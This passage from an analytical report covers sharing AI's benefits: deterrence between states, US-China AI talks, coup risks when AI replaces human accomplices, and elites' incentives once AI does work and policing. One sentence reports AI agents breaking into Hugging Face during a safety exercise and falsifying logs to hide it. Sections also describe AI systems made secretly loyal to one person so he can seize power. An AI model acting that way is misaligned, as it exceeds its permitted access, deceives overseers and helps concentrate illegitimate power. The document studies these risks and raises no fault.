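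In peacetime, a share costs the leader money but can make the laggard's citizens better off. MAIM costs less in direct payments, but delaying AI would delay the medicines and growth it might bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states under mutual threat would want AI systems that could prevail over a powerful adversary. Systems built for this purpose could be more inclined to seek power. But a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe, so MAIM's overall effect on safety is unclear.

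### Using a threat to obtain a share

Abecassis ends by recommending research into combining threats with credible assurances of benefit sharing. The example of the leader with a project worth 100 shows how threats and assurances could support each other. If the leader refuses to share, sabotage has a 30% chance of destroying the project, so the leader should be willing to give up as much as 30 to avoid an attack. Suppose destroying the project would be worth 40 to the laggard, and trying would cost it 5. The laggard then values sabotage at 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 7. Both sides would prefer any guaranteed share between 7 and 30 to sabotage, so the laggard could gain a share by threatening sabotage even if the threat is too unreliable to stop the project.

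The deal can survive some distrust. If the laggard thinks there is only a 40% chance that the leader will pay, it needs a promise of 17.5, which the leader would still be willing to make. But to make its threat credible, the laggard has to spy on the leader's companies and plant malicious software in their networks. If the leader found this software, it might suspect that the laggard would use it even after being paid. If the leader thinks there is a 50% chance of sabotage even after it pays, paying removes only half the danger, so it will give up no more than 15. That would be enough for a laggard that trusted the leader to pay, but it is less than the 17.5 that the doubtful laggard needs, so the deal fails if both sides have these doubts.

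Giving the laggard a share could also weaken the threat of sabotage that secured it. Suppose the laggard receives 15 and would lose this by attempting sabotage. It would then attack only if wrecking the project were worth about 67 to it, instead of 17. Knowing this, a leader could keep paying the share while making its project steadily more dangerous. To prevent this, the two sides could put assets in escrow and agree that the laggard receives them if the leader crosses a red line. The laggard would then lose less by attacking, but a third party would have to decide whether the leader had crossed the line.

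The leader may prefer to protect its data centres. If that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 30% to 10%, an attempt would be worth −1 to the laggard. The laggard would give up the idea, and the leader would no longer need to offer it anything. But the laggard would then have no share and more reason to fear what came next. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but a leader that feared theft or terrorism would find this hard to accept.

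### Alternatives to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to a race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because winning might not bring dominance, and the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because it could be catastrophic.

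Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but with these numbers it is still better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. Their case therefore depends on the last step, in which cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks and so raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They warn that their numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the one-in-three figure shouldn't be taken literally.

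They use "cooperation" to include joint safety research, measures against misuse, common rules, and inspections backed by sanctions. They are confident that cooperation is worth pursuing but unsure whether deterrence is. Sabotage might buy time for cooperation to succeed, or create so much hostility that cooperation becomes impossible.

Some writers on security would rather make attacks fail than threaten to carry them out. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather more intelligence on the other's progress, keep pace in AI, and protect its society against misuse and accidents. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies on each side being able to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side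 being able to destroy the other's forces in a first strike.

Mazarr thinks threats are unnecessary partly because he expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest. If he is right, weak promises and modest payments might also be enough. But if one state could suddenly pull far ahead, his plan would leave the laggard with only a promise of restraint from a better-protected leader. Hiding data centres would also make inspections harder.

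*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. It would reduce what an attacker could gain, but it would not give a laggard a stake in the leader's success.

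Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a different sense in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. They want the United States to take on fewer military commitments and concentrate on its economy, including rapid AI development at home. In their view, nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the country's existence. To secure access to chips and minerals, they therefore favour trade and diplomacy over punitive measures such as export controls. A government that accepted this view would have little reason to sabotage a rival or to offer it benefits for slowing down.

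### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both official statements. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement referred to AI. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November 2026.

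The channel could reduce the danger of misjudgement. If an AI agent broke into foreign computers by accident, the victim might mistake this for sabotage and respond in kind. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. In a recent case, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

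According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Triolo says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The channel is designed for emergencies, so it would not by itself let either side check whether the other was preparing a bid for dominance.

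Neither official statement on the AI dialogue offers the other country a share of AI's benefits. VOA reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, and that the experts it interviewed do not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. This makes a pact like Stafford and Trager's unlikely for now, though it does not rule out sharing income. At the summit, the two governments also activated a board for discussing investment, which they could in principle use to discuss shares in AI companies.

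Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard in that position may refuse to leave the race even in exchange for the leader's technology.

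## How sharing affects who will join a power grab

A secure share of AI's benefits can keep soldiers, officials and engineers from helping with a power grab. The more a plotter can offer them, the larger that share has to be. But if AI can do their jobs, the plotter may not need their help.

### What an accomplice stands to gain

Suppose a plotter asks an army officer to join him. The officer has a secure share worth y, which he forfeits by joining. The plot succeeds with probability p. If it does, k accomplices are supposed to divide spoils of S equally, but there is only a chance h that the new ruler pays them. If it fails, the officer suffers a loss L, such as prison. He joins if

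p × h × S/k − (1 − p) × L > y

Suppose the plot has a 30% chance of success and the spoils of 1,000 would be split among 100 accomplices. Each accomplice has a 50% chance of being paid if the plot succeeds, and loses 2 in punishment if it fails. The officer's cut would be 10, which is worth 1.5 after allowing for failure and non-payment. Subtracting the expected punishment of 1.4 makes joining worth only 0.1, so a very small share of AI's benefits keeps him out. If the plot needs just ten accomplices, his cut is 100 and joining is worth 13.6.

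A small plot is also harder to block, because the plotter can choose whom to ask. Suppose 1,000 officers could do the job. If the plotter needs 100 of them, the government has to satisfy 901 to leave the plotter one short, which takes about 90 in total at 0.1 each. If the plotter needs only ten, the government has to satisfy 991 at 13.6 each, for a total of almost 13,500, more than 13 times the spoils.

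The formula assumes that an officer who refuses to join keeps his share. This is true if the plot can't go ahead without him, but one officer in a hundred makes little difference to whether it succeeds, and if it does, the new ruler may take his share. If he would lose it, then with 100 accomplices he needs a share of about 0.14 to stay out when he thinks the plot has a 30% chance of success, and 43 when he thinks the chance is 90%. Shares therefore work best when potential recruits expect the plot to fail, so plotters have good reason to look as if they have already won.

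### Why a plotter needs people who could remove him

Recruits also have to worry that the plotter will stop needing them once he has won. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models this problem with a ruler who collects a steady income and occasionally has to fight a challenger. His captains fight each battle for him, but he pays them in the peaceful years between battles, when he could manage without them.

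In one example, the ruler collects 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. Challengers bring 30 captains, so a ruler with 30 has an even chance of winning. His captains will fight only if each receives at least 2.5 a year. Paying all 30 costs him 75 a year and leaves him 15.

Suppose the captains' only response to being cheated is to stay home at the next battle. The ruler could then keep all 90 a year until a challenger removed him. That is worth 360 to him in total, compared with 100 if he pays the captains, so he would cheat them, and nobody would join him in the first place. If the captains could depose him as soon as he cheated one of them, cheating would be worth nothing, so he would pay them and they would join.

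A leader can therefore gain support by giving his supporters the power to bring him down. Myerson calls a group with this power a strong court. Its members meet regularly, notice when one of them has a grievance, and act together.

Conspirators in a secret plot have trouble forming a court because they can't safely meet in large numbers or check whether the others have received what the plotter promised. In the recruitment example with 100 accomplices, joining is worth nothing if the chance of payment falls below about 47%. A president or general who plots from office has an advantage because his supporters already know one another and have seen him reward people.

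Some rulers, such as Stalin, terrorised their courtiers and survived. Myerson treats these cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged the leader. He assumes that every regime will eventually face a challenge it can survive only with its captains' willing help.

A leader's supporters can also protect a constitution. If they see a breach as a sign that he will cheat them too, he risks losing their support by breaking it. Myerson thinks a democracy is in danger when its most powerful leader can openly violate the constitution and still count on his supporters' trust. Supporters whose income depends on the law have more reason to withdraw that trust.

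### Sharing power with potential plotters

A government that wants to keep powerful insiders loyal also has to convince them that it will keep paying. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) makes a similar distinction between pure transfers of spoils and power sharing. Saudi Arabia is an example of pure transfers. Its citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for giving up political organisation, which leaves them no means of enforcing the deal. Under power sharing, a general with troops under his command can use them to protect his salary, but also to take over the government.

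Suppose a commander outside the government would have a 10% chance of seizing power if he rebelled. Success would be worth 100 to him and failure would lose him 5, so rebelling is worth 5.5 on average, and he rebels if he gets nothing. A salary of 20 would satisfy him if he could rely on it, but the government could stop paying once he had disbanded his forces. Giving him part of the army would let him defend his salary, but it might also raise his chance of seizing power to 30%. Rebelling would then be worth 26.5 on average, which is more than the salary.

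*The Enemy Within* (Roessler, 2011) found this trade-off in sub-Saharan Africa. Rulers who excluded an ethnic group from government reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of civil war. They were more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after such a purge, those allies and members of their ethnic group were 16 times as likely to rebel as when they had been at the top of the regime. Some of them may already have been turning against the ruler, so the purge may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a recruit who knew this history would have reason to doubt a plotter's promises.

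In *Ethnic politics and state power in Africa*, Roessler says rulers face a "coup-civil war trap". Giving rivals nothing risks a civil war, but giving them a place in government makes it easier for them to stage a coup.

Creating a parliament or a ruling party does not remove the dilemma. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that such institutions help a dictator share power only if his allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state.

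Sharing power with armed allies can be stable. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, point out that regimes founded by rebels usually last a long time. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and after years of fighting together the two sides trust each other's promises. If AI shifted power within months, the people sharing control of it would have little time to build that trust.

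### When AI replaces the accomplices

Coups are very rare in mature democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. The main risk it describes is that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials while obeying only one person.

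A power grab could require far fewer people with AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Someone with enough AI workers might carry out projects of that size without persuading so many people that the work was acceptable.

A leader might openly insist that military AI obey him, or the head of an AI company might make its systems secretly loyal to himself. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. An army would not have to be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Forethought published these scenarios in April 2025. They assume much more capable AI than existed then, and most also require armies or governments to hand over important work to it.

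In the recruitment model, AI reduces the number of accomplices, which makes each one's promised cut larger. It may also make them less likely to receive it. Forethought points out that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, and Myerson explains that a leader who can always recruit new supporters freely has no reason to pay the old ones. If AI cuts the number of accomplices from 100 to ten and the chance of payment from 50% to 5%, joining is worth 0.1 again. A small share of AI's benefits would then still be enough to keep recruits from joining.

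This protection could easily fail. Recruits might not realise that they were replaceable, or the plotter might pay them in advance. Recruits could also demand that the AI systems take orders from all of them jointly, or that the systems refuse any order to cheat them. The devices that might let a leading country commit to paying a rival could thus help a plotter commit to paying his accomplices. If the ten accomplices were certain of payment, joining would be worth 28.6 to each.

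If the plotter needs no accomplices, only his own calculation matters. Suppose ruling the country is worth 10,000 to him and a failed attempt would leave him 500 worse off. With a 30% chance of success, an attempt is worth 2,650, so he would turn down any smaller share offered for holding back. With a 2% chance, it is worth −290, so he would not try even if he were offered nothing. Reducing his chance of success is therefore much more promising than giving him a share.

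### Sharing access and control

Wider access to AI makes a power grab less likely to succeed because it helps other people notice and resist it. Forethought recommends that trusted outsiders get the same access to AI for strategy and general intellectual work as company executives and the head of state. These outsiders could include auditors and legislators from several parties. Forethought also recommends giving this access to many of a company's employees.

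The more dangerous an AI capability is, the less widely it should be shared. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, and tools for finding security flaws should go first to the people protecting critical systems. Each additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse, but leaving these capabilities to one person or small group makes a coup much easier.

Shared control forces a plotter to seek other people's cooperation again. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve any action by large groups of autonomous weapons. Suppose ten officials must all agree. The plotter can't replace a reluctant official with someone from a pool of 1,000, and an official who refuses can expect to keep his share because the plot can't go ahead. This makes paying insiders useful again. If joining is worth 13.6 to each official, the government could keep all ten loyal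 for slightly more than 136, compared with almost 13,500 when the plotter can recruit from the pool.

This fails if the leader can dismiss the officials and appoint his friends. The purges that Roessler studied show why control over appointments matters, since a leader may remove his recent allies first. Different parties or branches of government could each choose some of the officials, so that no leader could replace them all.

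Merging AI projects could undermine these checks. Forethought warns that a single national project might have no competitor skilled enough to find hidden loyalties in its systems, and would leave the armed forces dependent on one supplier. It accepts that centralisation could also reduce racing and improve security. A joint project meant to reduce rivalry between countries might therefore make a power grab easier at home, unless several bodies can inspect it and block its decisions.

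Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks they would still help, partly because some people will try to seize power only if they come across an easy opportunity. Most powerful people also have a reason to support safeguards because, as 80,000 Hours notes, they could lose out to a rival. Like deals between countries, safeguards are probably easier to agree on before anyone is confident of winning.

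### Binding insiders and giving outsiders something to defend

A share of AI's benefits deters an insider from joining a power grab only if he would lose it by joining. An engineer keeps a large bonus he has already received whether he helps or not, but he could lose payments due over the next five years. If the plotter is the chief executive of his company, shares in that company may encourage him to join, because they could become far more valuable if the plot succeeds. A public pension or a stake in many companies would deter him better.

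Most citizens will never be invited to join a plot, but they may be able to resist one. A share of AI's benefits gives them a reason to resist only if they expect the usurper to take it away. Someone who receives a dividend of 10 has little financial reason to resist a usurper who credibly promises 12. A vote on the size of the dividend gives citizens more to defend, since a usurper would probably abolish the vote.

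Even people who expect to lose a lot from a power grab may do nothing to stop it. Suppose a citizen would lose 500 under the usurper and protesting costs him 1. On financial grounds alone, he should protest only if doing so raises the chance of stopping the plot by more than 0.2 percentage points. One person in a crowd can't expect to make that much difference, but a union, a regional government or a rival AI company might. A dividend could even make resistance less likely if, as in Saudi Arabia, people give up the right to organise in return for it.

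AI may also weaken organised resistance. A strike puts little pressure on a ruler who can replace the strikers with AI, and such a ruler may also have less reason to fear a revolt. Besides an income, outsiders would then need access to capable AI and the legal authority to inspect or stop the ruler's systems.

### People who want power more than money

One objection is that people who try to seize power don't want money. The head of a leading AI company may already have more than he can spend, and a president may care far more about staying in office than getting rich.

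One objection to sharing is that it won't deter leaders who want power rather than money. The usual reply is that their helpers may want money. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and the leader has 20 devoted followers. He still has to persuade 80 others, and secure shares of AI's benefits could lead many of them to refuse. But if AI reduces the number he needs to ten, his devoted followers are enough, and giving everyone else shares no longer affects whether he can recruit the people he needs. The objection therefore becomes stronger as AI replaces the people a plot would need.

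Fear of punishment can also matter more than money. In the example with 100 accomplices, an officer whose refusal would not stop the plot needed a share of about 0.14 to stay out. If he expects a successful usurper to punish him with a loss of 20 for refusing, he needs about 8.7. Helping officers refuse together might be cheaper than paying each of them that much, because if most of them refuse, the usurper is unlikely to succeed and be able to punish anyone.

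Some would-be rulers might settle for a ministry or a seat on the board that controls an AI project. A position like that could satisfy an ambitious person who wouldn't settle for money, but it would also give him allies and inside knowledge. Like the commander who received part of the army, he might then have a better chance of seizing full control.

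## Whether elites still share when they no longer fear revolt

Ordinary people have often won a share of wealth and power because elites needed their work or feared a revolt. If AI does the work and the policing, a government or a few companies could stop sharing without a coup.

### Why an elite might give up the vote

One influential theory treats democracy as the solution to a commitment problem. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) describes a rich elite that holds all political power and a poor majority that can only threaten to revolt. The poor can make this threat only now and then, for example in a recession, when they have less to lose from turmoil. The elite can offer them transfers, but everyone expects these to stop when the crisis ends. If the poor would still prefer a revolution, the elite has to offer something that lasts, so it gives them the vote.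 As the majority, they can then set taxes even when they can't threaten revolt.

Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, puts this into a simple model. The poor would gain from a revolution if

θ > μ

where θ is the elite's share of national income and μ is the fraction of the economy that a revolution would destroy for good. Without any sharing, the poor get 1 − θ. A revolution in this model always succeeds and gives them everything that survives, 1 − μ. They gain if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which is the same as θ being larger than μ.

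Even then, transfers in years of crisis may be enough to satisfy them. This is the case if

(1 − θ) + wG ≥ 1 − μ

G is the most the poor could gain in a year by taxing the elite, as a share of national income, after allowing for the waste that high taxes cause. The weight w is the share of all present and future value that falls in years when the poor can threaten revolt. If people value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years for nine-tenths. So if the poor can threaten revolt now, and can do so in each later year with probability q, then w = 0.1 + 0.9q.

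Suppose national income is 100 and the elite takes 60 of it. A revolution would destroy 45, and the best tax for the poor would raise their income by 20. Averaged over all years, with later years counting for less, the poor can expect:

| Arrangement | Yearly income of the poor |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 40 |
| Revolution | 55 |
| Transfers under threat, if they can threaten revolt in 80% of years | 56.4 |
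| Transfers under threat, if they can threaten revolt in 10% of years | 43.8 |
| The vote | 60 |

If the poor can threaten revolt in most years, transfers alone prevent it and the elite stays in power. But if they can do so only one year in ten, transfers are worth too little to them, and the elite has to give them the vote. Even generous transfers now, followed by the vote at the next crisis, would be worth only about 51. The poor therefore need a lasting claim when threats are rare, because they can't count on another chance to demand their share.

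Citizens might also punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. Acemoglu shows that this threat would let the elite credibly promise some transfers in quiet years too. But if the next opportunity may be decades away, the threat is too remote to make a large promise credible.

In another version of the model, the elite can pay to repress a revolt. With the numbers above, repression one year in ten would cost the elite an average of 11.4 a year even if it took their whole income of 60 in each of those years, while democracy would cost them at least 20 a year. The elite would therefore grant democracy only if repression might fail, for instance because soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

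### Other explanations of democracy

Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to emerge mostly in countries with moderate inequality. In very equal countries the poor have little to gain from a revolt, and in very unequal ones the elite has so much to lose from democracy that it represses the poor instead. The political scientist Carles Boix argues instead that democracy becomes steadily more likely as inequality falls. He adds that elites resist democracy less when their wealth is mobile, because they can move it out of reach of high taxes. An AI company can't easily move a data centre, but it can copy a model to another country. If Boix is right, the company's owners might tolerate elections because voters could not tax them much.

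Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, think both theories are wrong about who is afraid. They think a rising middle class fears that the autocratic elite will seize its new wealth, so it demands political rights and has the money to fight for them. They therefore expect unequal ownership of land to hinder democracy and unequal incomes from a growing industry to help it. Britain was very unequal when it gave more people the vote in 1867, with a Gini coefficient of 0.51. China's was only 0.24 in 1880, but almost everyone there was poor and the country did not democratise.

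The people growing rich from AI would correspond to this middle class. They might demand independent courts and a say in government to protect their companies from the state. That could make the government less arbitrary without giving anything to people who had lost their jobs to AI. In the basic version of Ansell and Samuels' model, the masses play no part in the struggle.

*Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2012) examines how often fear of the poor led to the transitions to democracy that two standard datasets record between 1980 and 2000. It attributes a transition to distributive conflict if poorer groups, or parties and unions representing them, mobilised over inequality and threatened the rulers, and if the growing burden of repression then seemed to make the rulers compromise or leave. It applies this test generously, for example by including protests that also had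 other causes, yet only 55% of the transitions in one dataset and 58% in the other qualify. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) extends the count to 2008 and finds that about half the transitions qualify (42 of 79 in one dataset and 36 of 73 in the other).

In the remaining cases, rival elites pushed the rulers out, foreign governments or aid donors put pressure on them, or the rulers allowed elections because they expected to keep much of their influence. About 30% of the transitions between 1980 and 2000 took place in the most unequal third of countries, where Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, would have expected repression. Most of those transitions involved distributive conflict.

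Elites therefore sometimes give up power for reasons other than fear of the poor, but this is only mildly reassuring about AI. A ruler who holds elections because he expects to win them gives up little power, and all of these rulers still needed workers and soldiers. Haggard and Kaufman also counted potential unrest only where people had recently mobilised, so fear of a more distant revolt may explain some transitions they attribute to other causes. Aleman and Yang likewise find, in global data from 1970 to 1999, that demands for redistribution aren't enough to explain transitions, and that transitions depend mainly on how strongly people mobilise against the regime. Automated surveillance and policing could make mobilising much harder.

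### What changes if AI does the work and the policing

Acemoglu's model assumes that a revolution always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p and that the poor get nothing if it fails. In the example, the poor would gain by revolting only if p × 55 > 40, which requires a chance of success above about 73%. If AI police and soldiers reduced their chance below that, the elite could keep its 60 without sharing.

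But AI that took people's jobs would also leave them with less to lose. If their income fell from 40 to 5, a 9% chance of success would be enough to make a revolt worthwhile. If AI replaces workers well before it replaces soldiers and police, a period of mass unrest could give the elite strong reasons to share. If it replaces soldiers and police first, the elite may never face that pressure. Strikes, by contrast, lose their force as soon as machines can do the strikers' jobs, whether or not the police are still human.

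*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that automation could reverse the recent spread of democracy. Democracies were rare for most of history and became common only after industrialisation, which may have made elites more willing to accept them. If labour loses its value, elites have less reason to accept democracy and more to fear from it, because people without wages have more reason to vote for radical redistribution. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the normal form of government again.

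The historical part of this argument is plausible but hard to prove, because many other things changed as countries industrialised. In a handbook chapter on AI and democracy, Boix also argues that industrialisation helped to create mass politics by changing where people lived and worked and raising living standards. He adds that new weapons have repeatedly shifted power between states and their citizens.

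In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make competition between states central to their argument. Governments invest in schools and tolerate freedom partly because educated, productive citizens make a country rich and strong. If AI supplies the income and the army, a government gains little from funding schools or tolerating freedom, and if it keeps spending on its people, it may fall behind rivals that don't. Drago and Laine draw an analogy to ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. If only a few people control AI, it could concentrate power as bronze did.

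Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that owners of capital and workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that the threat of socialist revolution led industrial countries to build welfare states. If AI and robots end this mutual dependence, elites will have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to dismantle public education. AI companies could even gain the power to strike that workers once had, since one company could punish a whole country by cutting off software it needs.

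Acemoglu himself argues in his Nobel lecture, *Institutions, Technology, and Prosperity* (2025), that societies choose whether to develop technology that replaces workers or makes them more productive, so technology does not settle the outcome. He regards the belief that AGI is feasible and desirable as part of one particular vision of what digital technology is for. His latest book, described in *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026), calls for a "working-class liberalism" built on jobs, public services and shared prosperity. He says that supporters of democracy need "the working classes in [their] coalition", and that higher wages alone won't win workers' trust.

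A monthly payment to people without jobs would fall well short of what Acemoglu wants, which is for workers to organise and take part in government as well as earn more. But his approach assumes that employers will keep needing many workers. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, keeping people in work would cost more and more, and by Drago and Laine's argument, governments under pressure from rivals might refuse to pay. Acemoglu and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how far AI can replace people, and about whether countries could still choose to keep people in work if it can replace most of them.

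### What oil states show

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have worse governments and to do less for ordinary citizens. A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its people as much, so it depends less on their consent and skills.

Researchers dispute whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that this comparison could mislead, since oil countries also differ from others in their history. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals had made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross then argued that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s,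 when governments took control of revenue that foreign oil companies had kept. If they are right, the harm comes more from a ruler's direct control of the income than from the resource itself. This suggests that it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI.

Norway was already a stable democracy when oil companies found a large oil field off its coast in 1969. Voters could remove a government that misused the money, and the state had experienced officials and independent courts. Norway saves its oil income in a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, now about 3% a year. But the state still needed its people's work and taxes, so Norway's example does not show that democracy would survive if the state needed neither.

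Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of a permanent fund. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues. The constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend, which left even a popular payment in a democracy open to cuts. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's highest court later ruled that he had the power to do so.

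Oil monarchies such as Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens a high standard of living, even though they are not democracies and most citizens do little of the work that produces the oil. So rulers can share a lot with people whose labour they hardly need. But these states have few citizens to pay, and they exclude most of the migrants who do much of the work. Their rulers may also still fear unrest. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and pay, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict.

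Oil states still need soldiers, police and foreign workers, so a state run by AI could depend on people even less. But AI may produce far more wealth than oil and spread it across more countries. The record of oil states supports the worry that rulers whose income doesn't depend on their citizens share less power, but it is much weaker evidence that they would let those citizens go poor.

### Securing a claim before bargaining power disappears

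If people's bargaining power comes from their work and their ability to revolt, they should use it to secure a lasting claim on future output before AI takes both away. Suppose workers could now win a guaranteed 30% of future output by threatening a general strike, but each year there is a 20% chance that automation makes the threat permanently useless. If they wait three years, the threat has a 51% chance of still working, which gives them an expected share of about 15%. They would do better to accept any secure offer above 15% now than to wait.

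The elite has the opposite incentive. If it expects to have automated police in a few years, it can make temporary concessions, appoint a commission and wait. Workers might therefore strike or revolt early, for the same reason that a laggard might attack a leader about to become dominant. An early agreement would spare both sides this conflict, but only if the elite could not cancel it later.

A law is the quickest way to create a claim, but a later government can repeal it, as the cut to Alaska's dividend shows. If a law promising 30% has an even chance of surviving, the expected share is 15%, so workers who settle quickly for a weak guarantee may gain nothing.

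Ownership is somewhat harder to reverse. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, a government would have to seize property from millions of people, including its own supporters, to undo this. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that redistributing assets can make democracy last if the redistribution is hard to reverse, because voters then demand less from the rich each year. They give land reform and education as examples, though education would help much less if employers no longer needed educated workers. Carvalho also recommends strong competition policy, which would keep a few companies from owning most of the economy.

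Large transfers of property also risk provoking a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that when the rich expect radical reform, they may stage a coup before it takes effect, and they cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. If citizens wait until AI has made its owners enormously rich, there would be more wealth to redistribute, so the owners would have more reason to stop them. This is another reason to reach an agreement early, while nobody yet knows who will own the most valuable companies.

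Ownership and law both depend on who controls the means of enforcing them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the rich overthrow a democracy when they expect to lose less from a coup than from taxes. An army of obedient machines could greatly reduce their losses from a coup, so even voting rights won today might not last. Shared control over those machines is therefore the most important claim for citizens to secure, and they would have to do so while the police and army are still mostly people.

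*The Intelligence Curse* recommends preserving citizens' bargaining power by building AI that helps people remain economically useful and keeps any one group from monopolising AGI. If this works, citizens could renegotiate as circumstances change, without having to get every term right in advance. But it may not work, so they have reason to pursue legal and political guarantees too.

### Why elites might keep sharing anyway

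Elites are rarely united. Haggard and colleagues count 15 transitions between 1980 and 2008 in which a rival elite removed an authoritarian ruler and then opened the way to democracy. A company or party that is losing a struggle over AI might similarly offer the public a dividend or new political rights in return for support. Such an offer makes sense only if public support would help it win. Public support would still help in an election or a court case, but perhaps not in a conflict between automated armies.

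Acemoglu's lecture mentions two selfish reasons, besides fear of revolt, that elites have had to extend the vote. One theory is that they wanted a more productive workforce and extended the vote as part of investing in people's skills. That reason would disappear if AI did the work. Another is that a wider franchise reduced the costly trading of political favours. Factions within an elite might still value elections for that reason, or as a peaceful way to settle their disputes.

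Institutions and habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu notes in his Nobel lecture that norms affect how much inequality a society will accept. Many officials and business leaders would think it wrong to let fellow citizens go hungry. But in Acemoglu's account, institutions last largely because the groups that benefit from them use their power to defend them. If most people lost that power, the institutions would lose their main defenders. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but expect the incentives to prevail eventually, much as the spread of farming produced rigid hierarchies in most societies that adopted it. Norms might hold for a generation, which could be long enough to secure stronger guarantees, but they are not a permanent solution.

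Great wealth would also make sharing cheap. In the example, the poor had an income of 40 out of 100. If AI raised national income to 1,000, an elite that took everything could restore that income for 4% of the total, and even slight sympathy might be enough to persuade it to do so. However, rich countries give much less than 4% of their income in foreign aid, and they feel less obligation to foreigners than to their own citizens. Carvalho doubts that AI will bring such wealth, because people may stop learning skills that machines already have and human productivity could collapse. Drago and Laine argue that greed and competition between states continue at every level of wealth, so a government in an arms race could always find another use for the 4%.

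These considerations make mass destitution less likely than the bare model implies, especially in rich democracies with strong courts and a tradition of welfare. They do less to protect people's political power, because a wealthy elite can share its wealth generously without letting anyone vote it out.

### Payments that protect democracy and payments that replace it

A secure dividend can give citizens, and a plotter's potential helpers, something to protect from a power grab. But if a ruler who has already taken control pays a dividend of the same size, it can give people a reason to accept his rule.

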